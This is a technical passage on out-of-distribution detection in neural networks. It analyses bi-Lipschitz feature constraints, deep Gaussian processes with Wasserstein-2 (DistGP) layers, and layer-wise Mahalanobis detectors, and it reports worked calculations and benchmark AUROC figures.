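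In a 32 × 32 colour image with values between 0 and 1, sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 0.05 × √3072, or 2.8. Changing a 4 × 4 patch by 0.3 in every colour channel moves it only 0.3 × √48, or 2.1. If that patch is a small lesion in a medical image, the harmless change is larger than the important one. A map that preserved distances exactly would still place the noisy image farther from the original than the image with the lesion.

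Liu and colleagues anticipate this objection. They define distance by a metric that reflects meaning, and argue that the two bounds usually lead a network to preserve this distance. In their account, the upper bound keeps the features from changing too much in response to meaningless pixel changes, and the lower bound keeps them from changing too little in response to meaningful ones.

The argument is weak because neither bound distinguishes the lesion from the noise. The upper bound limits the network's response to both equally, and the lower bound requires the network to preserve some of the noise. The proof would work with another norm if the residual branches were Lipschitz in that norm, but spectral normalisation controls their Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. Any tendency to preserve meaning has to come from the labels, the architecture or pretraining.

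Loose bounds allow the network to place the image with the lesion farther from the original than the noisy image, which requires changing the ratio of the two distances by a factor of at least 1.33. A single block with a = 0.5 allows a factor of 3, and ten blocks allow 59,049. But loose bounds also permit collapse, because the network can shrink a coordinate that an OOD detector needs. Tightening the bounds limits this shrinking but also preserves pixel distance, since the constraint does not specify which differences to keep.

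The reply is more convincing when the input to the constrained layers is already meaningful. In the BERT experiment, the constrained layer receives features from a pretrained language model, and distances between these features may reflect meaning much better than distances between pixels do. Liu and colleagues also note that pretraining and data augmentation can improve a network's uncertainty, but they don't settle whether this happens because the network becomes closer to bi-Lipschitz.

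### Learned prototypes and neural collapse

DDAR (discriminant distance-aware representation), a later method, drops the Lipschitz constraint and instead compares the features with a set of prototypes learned together with the network. It therefore doesn't need to preserve pixel distances, and it works with architectures that lack skip connections. However, the prototypes can't undo a collapse, because two inputs with the same features are at the same distance from every prototype. They can protect against collapse only by influencing the features during training, and DDAR offers no bound on that effect.

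Findings on *neural collapse* also give reason to question whether features need to preserve every distance. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in 2020. Late in the training of many classifiers, the features of training inputs in each class contract towards the class mean, and the class means spread out at equal angles. This differs from feature collapse, in which the network maps OOD inputs to the same features as training inputs. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan reported in 2025 that stronger neural collapse goes with better OOD detection but worse generalisation to new data distributions.

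In the two-coordinate example, tight classes can help detection. Suppose the first feature is −1 for class A and 1 for class B, and the second is max(0, |x₂| − 2). Almost all training inputs have |x₂| below 2, which is four standard deviations, so each class contracts to nearly a single point. The input (2, 10) has a second feature of 8, so it is easy to detect. This network violates the bi-Lipschitz condition because it gives (2, 0) and (2, 1) the same features, but neither input is unusual.

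The condition is therefore stricter than detection requires. Detection requires OOD inputs to stay away from the training features, but it isn't harmed if familiar inputs merge with one another. However, ordinary training doesn't push the network to learn the second feature, because that feature is zero on nearly all the training data. The network with the single feature x₁ classifies just as well, and its classes can also be fully contracted if its last layer maps them to −1 and 1, but it still can't distinguish (2, 10) from class B.

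## Distances carried through every hidden layer

Once a network has dropped the coordinate x₂, no last-layer method can distinguish the input (2, 10) from the centre of class B. If each layer outputs a distribution instead of a single value, the distributions for these two inputs can have the same mean but different widths, and the next layer can use the width. Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in *Hierarchical Gaussian Processes with Wasserstein-2 Kernels* after finding that ordinary deep Gaussian processes lose the information that an input is an outlier.

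### Deep Gaussian processes

A deep Gaussian process, which Damianou and Lawrence introduced in 2013, is a chain of GPs in which the output of each is the input to the next:

f(x) = f_L( … f₂(f₁(x)) … )

A hidden layer usually contains several sparse GPs, one per unit, each with its own inducing points and non-parametric variance. The second layer's inducing points lie in the space of first-layer outputs, not the input space.

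The first layer maps each input to a Gaussian distribution. An exact prediction would average the second layer's output over that Gaussian, and do the same for each later layer, but these integrals have no closed form. The usual training method, from Salimbeni and Deisenroth (2017), draws one random sample from each layer's Gaussian and passes it to the next layer as if it were an exact value.

### How sampling hides an outlier

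The sample contains no record of how wide its Gaussian was. Suppose the first layer gives a familiar input the distribution N(1, 0.1²) and an outlier the distribution N(0, 1), which is the layer's prior. The second layer has inducing points every 0.5 units from −3 to 3, and its kernel is exp(−d²/l²) with l = 1, where d is the distance between two values. (Popescu and colleagues usually leave out the factor ½ found in the RBF kernel used so far.)

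Any sample between −3 and 3 lies between two inducing points that are 0.5 apart. If the layer had only those two, the variance halfway between them would be

1 − 2e^(−0.125) / (1 + e^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.008

and the other inducing points can only lower it. About 99.7% of the outlier's samples fall in this range. The second layer therefore almost always gives the outlier a non-parametric variance below 0.008, about as low as the familiar input's, although the first layer gave it the maximum of 1.

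With a zero-mean prior, the first layer's mean returns to zero far from the data. Zero is often in the middle of the range that the familiar inputs occupy, so an outlier's samples tend to land among them. Popescu and colleagues show this in a toy regression with two hidden layers. The first layer correctly gave an outlier at −7.5 a high variance. But it mapped the training inputs to values between −2 and 1, and the outlier's samples landed among them, so the final non-parametric variance was close to zero.

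Adding inducing points normally makes a sparse GP more accurate, but here it makes detection worse because it leaves fewer places where an outlier's sample can be far from all of them. When Popescu and colleagues trained deep GPs on data between −5 and 5, the distributional uncertainty outside that range gradually disappeared as they increased the number of inducing points.

### Can the total variance still flag the outlier?

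The outlier's samples still vary a lot, so the second layer may produce widely varying outputs from them. That variation appears in the total variance even if the non-parametric part is gone. Let the first layer give an input the mean m and variance V. If g(f) is the second layer's predicted mean at a hidden value f and w(f) is its variance there, the total variance at the output is approximately

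w(m) + V [ ½ w″(m) + g′(m)² ]

where primes are derivatives. Popescu and colleagues compare a familiar input, with mean m_in and variance V_in, to an outlier with mean 0 and the full prior variance σ². They assume inducing points spread evenly from −3σ to 3σ, which makes w about the same everywhere and w″ negligible. The outlier then has the higher total variance if

g′(m_in)² / g′(0)² ≤ σ² / V_in

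With σ² = 1 and V_in = 0.01, the second layer's mean may be up to ten times steeper at the familiar input than at zero. The condition fails if the mean is nearly flat at zero, which training does not prevent.

The approximation replaces g with a straight line near m, which is reasonable for a narrow Gaussian but not for an outlier's wide one. Two simple choices of g show the size of the error. The familiar input is distributed as N(1, 0.1²) and the outlier as N(0, 1), and w is zero. These figures are an original calculation.

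| Second-layer mean | Input | Approximate total variance | Exact total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(f) = sin f | familiar | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| g(f) = sin f | outlier | 1 | 0.43 |
| g(f) = cos f | familiar | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| g(f) = cos f | outlier | 0 | 0.20 |

The cosine is flat at zero, so the condition fails, yet the outlier's exact variance is still almost thirty times the familiar input's. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary, since total variance in a deep GP can stay high for outliers even when the condition fails, as it did in the toy regression. But total variance also rises for familiar inputs with noisy labels, so it does not measure distributional uncertainty alone.

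The non-parametric variance can persist if the second layer has no inducing points near zero. A binary classifier might achieve this by mapping one class well below zero and the other well above. Popescu and colleagues claim that, for inducing points at −c and c, an outlier's expected non-parametric variance is at least its value at zero if the second layer's lengthscale satisfies l² ≥ 2c².

That claim is wrong, because the derivative in the proof leaves out a term. The variance has a local peak at zero, the midpoint of the gap, so it is lower on average over samples scattered narrowly around zero. With c equal to three standard deviations of the outlier's Gaussian, l² = 2c² and the kernel exp(−d²/2l²) used in that proof, the variance is 0.11 at zero and averages 0.09 over the samples. A lengthscale this long makes the variance small throughout the gap. If l is instead one standard deviation,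 the average is 0.94, so the gap does preserve the signal, but only with a short lengthscale.

### A kernel that compares distributions

Passing on the whole Gaussian instead of a sample requires a kernel that takes distributions as inputs. The *Wasserstein-2 distance* between two distributions is the root of the smallest mean squared distance over which one has to move probability to turn the first into the second. For one-dimensional Gaussians with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is given by

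W₂² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

An RBF kernel for a layer with several units, each with its own lengthscale l_d, is then

k = σ² exp( −Σ_d W₂² / l_d² )

where W₂² is the squared distance between the two distributions at unit d. Bachoc and colleagues proved in 2017 that this is a valid kernel, and called a GP that uses it a *distributional Gaussian process* (DistGP). For Gaussians this is easy to see, because W₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the points (m₁, s₁) and (m₂, s₂). The kernel is the familiar RBF kernel with the standard deviation added as an extra coordinate.

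The inducing points are now distributions too, and training adjusts their means and variances. For example, a layer could have kernel variance 1, lengthscale 1 and a single inducing distribution N(0, 0.1²).

| Hidden distribution of the input | W₂ to the inducing distribution | Kernel value | Non-parametric variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 0.1²) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| N(0, 0.5²) | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
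| N(0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| N(0.9, 0.1²) | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The outlier in the third row has the same mean as the familiar input in the first, but its variance is 0.80 instead of 0. An ordinary kernel applied to the means would give zero for both. The last row shows that a change in width has exactly the same effect on the kernel used here as an equal change in mean.

The width could also distinguish the input (2, 10) from the centre of class B. Suppose the first layer's mean depends only on x₁, so it is 2 for both points. If the layer's GP measures distance in both coordinates, it gives (2, 10) nearly the full prior variance, and the next layer can detect the difference.

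### The hybrid kernel

Stacking Wasserstein-2 kernels does not work if every layer has a zero-mean prior. Before training, the first layer gives every input the distribution N(0, σ²), so all Wasserstein-2 distances between inputs are zero. The second layer then correlates all inputs perfectly, and every function drawn from its prior is constant. An ordinary deep GP avoids this problem because the samples it passes on differ between inputs.

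Popescu and colleagues therefore use both the sample and the distribution. Their hybrid kernel multiplies an ordinary RBF kernel on the samples by a Wasserstein-2 factor on the Gaussians they came from:

k_hybrid = k_RBF(sample, sample′) · exp( −Σ_d W₂² / l_d² )

The form comes from a kernel for matching surfaces in medical images, which compares the positions of points and the direction the surface faces at each one. The Wasserstein-2 factor is always 1 before training and the model is the same as a deep GP, but the two behave differently after training.

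In the worked example, an outlier's sample may land exactly on the sample from the inducing distribution, which makes the first factor 1. The second factor is still 0.44, so the non-parametric variance is still 0.80. This lower limit holds for any number of inducing distributions, provided that they all have a standard deviation of 0.1. Whatever their means, the difference in width multiplies the outlier's kernel value with each of them by e^(−0.81). Covering the hidden space with inducing distributions therefore no longer brings the outlier's variance close to zero.

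That condition matters because training can also adjust the widths of the inducing distributions, and one with a standard deviation of 1 could match the outlier. Popescu and colleagues prove that the outlier keeps the higher variance if the inducing variance is much smaller than σ² and close to V_in. However, their proof, which uses one inducing distribution with a mean halfway between those of the two inputs, only requires the inducing standard deviation to be closer to the familiar input's than to the outlier's. If the inputs' standard deviations are 0.1 and 1, it has to be below 0.55.

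They expect training to satisfy the condition by drawing the inducing distributions towards the training data, and they start the inducing variances low to encourage this, but nothing enforces the condition. They suggest that future work pass a set of input-space inducing points through all the layers, which would give the inducing distributions the same variances as familiar inputs.

In experiments, the hybrid kernel detected out-of-distribution inputs better than the ordinary deep GP in almost every comparison and worse in none, but its performance still depended on the number of inducing points. In three-layer convolutional networks trained on MNIST, doubling the inducing points from 50 to 100 lowered AUROC on clothing images from 0.94 to 0.84 for the ordinary deep GP and from 0.96 to 0.92 for the hybrid. On NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, the same change lowered the hybrid's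 AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86 and raised the ordinary deep GP's from 0.64 to 0.70.

The hybrid kernel also keeps some drawbacks of sampling. In a layer with 64 units and standard deviations of 0.1, two samples from the same distribution have an average squared distance of 2 × 64 × 0.01 = 1.28. With lengthscales of 1, the RBF factor for that distance is 0.28. A familiar input that matches an inducing distribution exactly would then have a variance of about 0.92, higher than the outlier's 0.80 in the one-unit example. With five units, as in these experiments, the variance is 0.18. Popescu and colleagues argue that the Wasserstein-2 factor makes the hybrid kernel less vulnerable to wide layers. But that factor never exceeds 1, so it cannot raise a kernel value that sampling noise has made small.

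### The deterministic stack

In *Distributional Gaussian Process Layers for Outlier Detection in Image Segmentation*, Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2021) also attribute a version without sampling to the 2020 preprint. Each hidden layer passes on only its means and variances, and the next layer compares them using only the Wasserstein-2 kernel. This allows prediction in a single pass.

The 2022 form, which Popescu and colleagues call deep Wasserstein kernel learning, avoids the constant prior by giving the hidden layers nonzero means. Each layer's prior mean is a projection of its input onto the leading principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Inputs with different projections therefore have different hidden distributions even before training.

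In an ordinary deep GP, these projections can hide outliers when a hidden layer has fewer units than its input has dimensions. If an outlier differs from the training data only in a direction that the projection drops, its hidden mean is the same as a training input's, and low uncertainty extends along that direction into regions with no data. Popescu and colleagues observed this on a two-dimensional, banana-shaped dataset. With the hybrid kernel, the projection had only a slight effect because the width still reflected the outlier's distance from the data.

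The deterministic stack treats each hidden distribution as a set of features, whereas a full Bayesian treatment of a deep GP would average over it. This makes the stack a form of deep kernel learning in which every feature has a standard deviation. The standard deviations are hard to discard, because each unit's mean and standard deviation share a lengthscale. A lengthscale short enough to make the next layer sensitive to the mean also makes it sensitive to the standard deviation.

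However, the means can become much larger than the widths, because a projected mean can be any size but a unit's non-parametric variance cannot exceed its kernel variance. If the means vary by tens, the layer may learn a lengthscale of 10. The outlier in the worked example would then have a non-parametric variance of only 0.016.

The lengthscale also affects whether the signal survives many layers. In the following original calculation, every layer has a kernel variance of 1 and the same inducing distribution, N(0, 0.1²). A familiar input therefore has this distribution at every layer. The outlier leaves the first layer with the distribution N(0, 1).

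| Layer | Outlier's non-parametric variance, l = 1 | Outlier's non-parametric variance, l = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

The outlier's non-parametric variance settles at about 0.60 with a lengthscale of 1, but keeps falling towards zero with a lengthscale of 1.5. Each layer gives the outlier a slightly narrower distribution, which brings it closer to the next layer's inducing distribution. The familiar input's variance is zero throughout, so the outlier's is always higher. But real familiar inputs don't all match an inducing distribution exactly, and an outlier's variance of 0.04 would be hard to tell apart from their ordinary variation.

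### The convolutional DistGP layer

Earlier convolutional deep GPs applied a GP to every patch of the previous layer. Their inducing points have as many dimensions as a patch has values, which makes them hard to optimise when a layer has many channels. Popescu and colleagues keep that design only for the first layer. In later layers they split the work between an ordinary linear filter and a small GP, as follows:

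1. A sparse GP takes each patch of the image and outputs a mean and a variance for every channel at that location.
2. A filter with weights A combines the outputs at neighbouring locations. It applies A to the means and the squared weights A² to the variances.
3. A DistGP takes the filtered means and variances at a single location, compares them with its inducing distributions and outputs a new mean and variance. It replaces the fixed activation function of an ordinary network, such as ReLU.
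4. Further layers repeat steps 2 and 3. At the last layer, the non-parametric variance is the distributional uncertainty.

For brain scans, the network has one patch GP and two DistGP layers, with filters of 5 × 5 × 5 voxels. Each DistGP outputs two channels, so a GP applied to whole patches would need inducing points with 5³ × 2 = 250 dimensions. The filter instead produces 12 channels at each location, so the inducing distributions need only 12 dimensions.

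Squaring the weights gives the correct variance for a weighted sum of independent variables, but neighbouring outputs are not independent because their patches overlap. Two 5 × 5 patches one pixel apart share 20 of their 25 pixels, so the GP's errors on them probably have the same sign.

This matters for a filter that averages nine neighbouring locations. If an outlier has a standard deviation of 1 at all nine, the rule gives the average a standard deviation of only 1/3, whereas perfectly correlated outputs would keep it at 1. A familiar input's standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.033, so the gap between the two inputs shrinks from 0.9 to 0.3. With a lengthscale of 1 and an inducing distribution that matches the familiar input, the next DistGP gives the outlier a non-parametric variance of 0.16 instead of 0.80. Larger weights would restore the standard deviation, but they would also enlarge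 any difference in mean.

The squared weights also have an advantage, because they are never negative. If an outlier has a higher variance than a familiar input at every location and channel under the filter, its filtered variance can't be lower, though the difference may shrink. By contrast, a filter can cancel a difference between two sets of means, because either the weights or the differences can be negative. For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 turn a difference of (0.8, −0.6) into zero.

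For architectures with average pooling, Popescu and colleagues use a Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared Wasserstein-2 distance to those being pooled. For one-dimensional Gaussians, the barycentre's mean and standard deviation are the averages of the individual means and standard deviations. Pooling therefore preserves an outlier's standard deviation better than averaging with a filter does. For example, pooling four locations that each have a standard deviation of 1 gives 1, whereas a filter with four weights of 1/4 gives 0.5.

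### What the distance bounds prove

Popescu and colleagues want inputs identified as outliers in one layer to remain outliers in the layers above. To support this, they prove that neither the filter nor the DistGP can stretch Wasserstein-2 distances by more than a fixed factor. The 2022 paper repeats both results.

For a filter with C inputs and one output, the squared distance grows by a factor of at most √C‖A‖², where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This bound is correct, but one step of its proof is false. The step assumes that two vectors differ at least as much in the sum of their absolute entries as in their Euclidean length, but (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same sum and different lengths. The bound follows instead from the triangle inequality, which shows that the standard deviation of the output changes by at most ‖A‖ times the change in the standard deviations of the inputs.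 The same is true of the means, and squaring both gives the smaller factor ‖A‖².

The extra √C affects the model because Popescu and colleagues rescale the weights to make their factor equal 1. With 16 inputs, this requires ‖A‖² to be 1/4. By the smaller factor, each output channel then shrinks every distance by at least half, even though the constraint is meant to preserve distances. Several channels together can make up for this, but only if their weights respond to different parts of the input.

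The bound for the DistGP is local. It covers pairs of distributions for which W₂/l² lies between 0.125 and 1, and its proof assumes that one of the two lies at an inducing distribution. Outliers further away than this are outside its scope. For kernel variance σ², the factor is

(4σ²/l)² ( ‖K⁻¹m‖² + ‖K⁻¹(K − S)K⁻¹‖ )

where K is the kernel matrix of the inducing distributions, and m and S are the mean and covariance of the inducing values. With the values used for the table of layers and l = 1, it is 15.8, again for squared distances. It would therefore allow the distance between the outlier and the familiar input to grow about fourfold, while the actual distance falls from 0.90 to 0.80.

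Both results are upper bounds, so they limit how much a layer can increase the distance between two inputs. This could reduce false alarms by keeping similar familiar inputs close together, but the layers can still shrink the distance between an outlier and the inliers until the network can't tell them apart. In the example with a lengthscale of 1.5, the distance falls from 0.90 to 0.11 after six layers, although every layer satisfies an upper bound with a factor of 1. The bounds therefore don't justify the claim, made in both the 2021 and 2022 papers, that they will keep the distance between outliers and inliers constant. A bi-Lipschitz map would rule out this shrinkage with a lower bound, but neither paper contains a proof of one for these layers.

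### When features collapse with depth

The 2022 paper approaches collapse from the other side, with a condition under which it is certain. Popescu and colleagues consider the values that the network's prior gives to any two inputs, and ask what happens to the difference between them as the number of layers grows. Write D for the number of units in a layer and w for the squared length of its normalised filter weights. The difference tends to zero with probability 1 if

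D²w ≤ 1 at each layer, and D·w + σ²/(2l²) ≤ 1 at the last layer

where σ² and l are the kernel variance and lengthscale of the last layer. With σ = l = 1, the last term is 0.5, so D·w can be at most 0.5. Small weights and narrow layers therefore lead to collapse, and so does a small kernel variance relative to the lengthscale. Only the last layer's kernel appears in the condition, unlike the corresponding result for ordinary deep GPs, which involves the kernels of all the layers. The remark that follows the proposition prints a different product of layer sizes, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

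Popescu and colleagues say that such equations allow precise control over feature collapse. The condition is sufficient for collapse, but they don't show that it is necessary, so a network that doesn't meet it may still collapse. The condition also concerns the prior as the number of layers grows, whereas their best models have three layers and trained weights. Finally, it describes all inputs merging, including familiar ones, but a trained network could keep the training inputs apart and still map an outlier onto one of them.

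The same gap weakens a comparison in the 2020 paper. Popescu and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for familiar inputs to merge in a deep GP and a stricter one for the hybrid kernel. They conclude that the hybrid kernel protects better against collapse. But a stricter sufficient condition only means that their proof covers fewer cases of collapse, and collapse may still be just as common with the hybrid kernel.

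The distance bounds require small filter weights, but the collapse condition shows that small weights can make inputs indistinguishable. Popescu and colleagues saw a similar effect in an experiment with two hidden layers of 50 units. When they limited the stretching factor to 1, the hidden values at different inputs became more strongly correlated and the predictions smoother. The unconstrained DistGP network had weaker correlations between distant inputs, and standard deep kernel learning with inducing points had the weakest. Ober and colleagues had argued that the training objective of an exact GP could reward excessive correlation. Popescu and colleagues show that this could in theory also happen with a sparse GP, but they did not see it in practice.

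### Gaps and thinned data

The theory does not establish whether trained networks remain uncertain where data are missing. Popescu and colleagues tested this on a one-dimensional regression dataset, with training inputs from 0 to 2 and from 4 to 6.5. A three-layer DistGP network had high distributional uncertainty in the gap, very similar to that of a single-layer sparse GP. The mean-field networks of Foong and colleagues failed on this kind of problem.

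In a second test, some of the training points between 0 and 2.5 were removed, leaving the interval sparse but not empty. The within-data uncertainty, which comes from the inducing values, rose substantially there. This matches the intended design, in which the non-parametric part responds to regions without data and the within-data part responds to regions with too little.

A third test examined the constraint on stretching in a toy classification problem, using a network with two hidden layers of five units each. The constraint smoothed the predictions slightly and made the distributional uncertainty follow the training data more closely, especially in the second hidden layer. This is some evidence that an upper bound helps in practice, even though the theory doesn't explain why it should preserve outliers.

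All three tests rely on visual comparisons in one or two dimensions, where a GP on the raw inputs already works well. They show that a few DistGP layers can preserve the uncertainty of a shallow GP. Images are a harder test because distances between raw images are much less informative. The patch GP reduces this problem by comparing 5 × 5 patches instead of whole images. But an image made of familiar patches in an unfamiliar arrangement has a low variance at the first layer, so later layers can only detect the unfamiliar arrangement from the first layer's means.

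### Accuracy and cost

Carrying distributions through the network lowers accuracy on hard tasks. The table compares the test accuracies of DistGP networks in the 2022 paper with those of DeepConvGP, the earlier design with a GP on the patches of every layer. Popescu and colleagues took the DeepConvGP results from its original publication.

| Hidden layers | CIFAR-10, DeepConvGP | CIFAR-10, DistGP | MNIST, DeepConvGP | MNIST, DistGP |
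|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.65% | 70.12% | 98.38% | 99.01% |
| 2 | 73.85% | 76.54% | 99.24% | 99.43% |
| 3 | 75.89% | 78.49% | 99.44% | 99.67% |

DistGP layers outperform the earlier convolutional GPs at every depth, with the largest gain for a single hidden layer. But DistGP's 78.5% on CIFAR-10 is far below the 95.6% that van Amersfoort and colleagues reached with DUE, which has a GP only in the output layer. GPDNN, another deep-kernel classifier, reached 93.0% with 40 layers. On CIFAR-10, DistGP networks with 18 layers did worse than the one with three, reaching 74.6% with a ResNet design and 75.3% with a DenseNet design, whereas ordinary networks with these designs benefit from depth. On MNIST, the two designs scored 99.52% and 99.75%, close to the three-layer result.

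Popescu and colleagues suspect the approximation to the posterior, which treats the inducing values of different layers as independent. They suggest modelling the correlations between layers, and leave open which architectures and starting values suit stacked GPs. The shrinking widths in the table of layers might also contribute to poor detection at depth, but they would not by themselves explain the loss of accuracy.

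On brain scans, accuracy is less of a problem. The three-layer network had Dice overlaps of 0.83 for cerebrospinal fluid, 0.82 for grey matter and 0.87 for white matter, compared with 0.85, 0.89 and 0.86 for a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, with 12 convolutional layers in its encoder and decoder. The small network is competitive except on grey matter. In the same study, it also located tumours better than three last-layer and output-level methods did.

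The amount of computation limits how far the approach can scale. Every layer inverts a kernel matrix and computes its determinant at each training step. With 250 inducing distributions, computing the variance at a single location then takes about 62,500 more multiplications, while a ReLU needs one comparison. The brain network processes a scan in blocks of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels but labels only the central 16 × 16 × 16, so it must stitch many blocks together to cover the whole brain. Popescu and colleagues list training speed as a limitation and suggest GP methods that avoid matrix inversion as a possible remedy.

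## Distances read from intermediate layers of a trained network

DistGP layers, which pass a mean and a variance from each layer to the next, require training a new and slower network, often with some loss of accuracy. Another method uses the hidden layers of an existing classifier without changing it, which takes less computation. It records the network's activations on the training images at several depths and fits a distance or density model to each set. It then scores a new input at every chosen layer. An earlier layer may still contain whatever makes an input unusual, even if the last layer has discarded it.

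### The layer-wise Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a version that later papers often use as a baseline. Let f_ℓ(x) be the activations of layer ℓ. The method has four steps:

1. Average every channel over its spatial positions, so that a layer with 512 channels gives 512 numbers per image.
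2. For each layer, compute the mean μ_ℓ,c of these vectors for every class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ_ℓ that all the classes share. Σ_ℓ is the average of (f_ℓ(xᵢ) − μ_ℓ,c)(f_ℓ(xᵢ) − μ_ℓ,c)ᵀ over all training images, where c is the class of image i.
3. For a new input, find the nearest class at each layer:

   M_ℓ(x) = max over c of −(f_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ,c)ᵀ Σ_ℓ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ,c)

4. Add the layers up with a weight α_ℓ for each, and flag the input if Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x) is low.

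M_ℓ is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures deviations in units of standard deviation and accounts for correlations between features. Lee and colleagues also shift each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it, because this tends to reduce the distance more for familiar inputs. The shift requires a gradient for every layer, so the method then needs more than a single pass.

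For a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, the last-layer score alone had an AUROC of 0.939. Adding scores from the other layers raised it to 0.984, nudging the input instead raised it to 0.983, and doing both raised it to 0.991.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians by noting that if each class's features are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. They infer that the features of a trained softmax network might be Gaussian. The inference is weak because other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. It also doesn't extend to earlier layers, which don't feed the softmax directly.

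DDU fits a separate Gaussian to the last-layer features of each class, which leaves it short of data for each covariance matrix. Sharing one matrix across classes eases this shortage because CIFAR-100, for example, has 500 training images per class but 50,000 in total. However, a shared matrix fits classes of unequal spread poorly. In the earlier example of two such classes with 640 features, a threshold that suits the wider class accepts outliers near the narrower one up to a squared distance of 1,527 under DDU and 2,560 with a shared covariance.

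### Weights fitted to the outliers

The weights α_ℓ come from a logistic regression that separates familiar images from OOD ones. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues fitted it to 1,000 images of each kind, taking the OOD images from the same dataset as the OOD test images. For a detector tested on SVHN's house-number digits, for example, they fitted the weights using other SVHN images. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, describe this need for OOD data as a limitation of the method.

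Lee and colleagues recognised that such data may not exist in practice, so they repeated the tuning with adversarial images in place of the outliers. They made these by changing each pixel of a familiar image slightly in the direction that raises the network's loss. The table shows the AUROC of their ResNet under both procedures.

| Training data | OOD images | Tuned on the same kind of OOD images | Tuned on adversarial images |
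|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.991 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.984 | 0.844 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.982 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.982 | 0.823 |

The method keeps its performance without OOD data on CIFAR-10, as the paper claims, but not with this network on CIFAR-100. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images, it detects 91.9% of SVHN digits when tuned on OOD data but only 41.9% when tuned on adversarial examples instead. It still beats ODIN, the softmax-based detector, when both are tuned on adversarial examples.

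Equal weights would avoid the tuning, but a layer's score depends on its width. For Gaussian features in M dimensions, the squared distance of a familiar input has a mean of M and a standard deviation of √(2M). That is 64 ± 11 for a layer with 64 channels and 512 ± 32 for one with 512, so the wider layer dominates an unweighted sum. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes work on chest X-rays that divides each score by the number of channels. The standard deviations then become 0.18 and 0.06, so the narrow layer dominates instead. Standardizing each layer's score by its mean and standard deviation on the training data puts the layers on the same scale and needs no outliers.

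### No single layer suits every outlier

*On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) uses that normalisation in its own method. Its networks learned to recognise pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) from chest X-rays showing no medical devices. In one test, the OOD images were X-rays with pacemakers. In the other, the network had trained only on X-rays of men, and the OOD images were X-rays of women. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18.

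| Score | Pacemakers | Unseen sex |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of three | 0.597 | 0.583 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis, equal sum over layers | 0.645 | 0.643 |
| Equal sum without the last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Best single position, chosen with the outliers | 0.751 | 0.722 |

Distances from the last hidden layer detect out-of-distribution inputs little better than chance, as expected if the network has discarded features that don't help to diagnose an effusion. Leaving this layer out of the sum improves detection more than any weighting that counts it equally with the others. But the best position in the network differs between the two tests, and in another experiment, with artificial squares and rings drawn on the scans, the best weights for one shape worsened detection of the other.

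Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore propose placing four detectors at different depths and flagging a scan if any detector flags it. With a separate threshold for each detector, this method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on familiar and OOD scans) of 71.4% on both tests together, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum. They chose the thresholds using the OOD scans, so 71.4% is an upper bound. Using several detectors this way also produces more false alarms than using one. If each wrongly flags 5% of familiar scans and their errors are independent, the four together wrongly flag 18.5%. Each detector's false-alarm rate would have to be 1.3% to bring the total back to 5%.

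Postels and colleagues studied the effect of depth using densities instead of distances. They reduced a layer's activations with principal component analysis, fitted a mixture of five Gaussians to each class, and used the negative log density as the uncertainty. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, five times each. The table shows the average AUROC for the ResNet at four depths, with an ensemble of ten networks for comparison. Layer 34, the deepest, has only ten dimensions.

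| Training data | OOD images | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| SVHN | SVHN rotated by 90° | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (photographs) | 0.790 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.651 | 0.806 |
| CIFAR-10 | White noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |

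Distances from early layers are often the best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and they detect noise perfectly. They do poorly on rotated digits because the first layers of a convolutional network respond to local properties such as edges, texture and brightness, and a rotated digit has much the same edges as an upright one. Distances from the deepest layer detect rotated digits much better.

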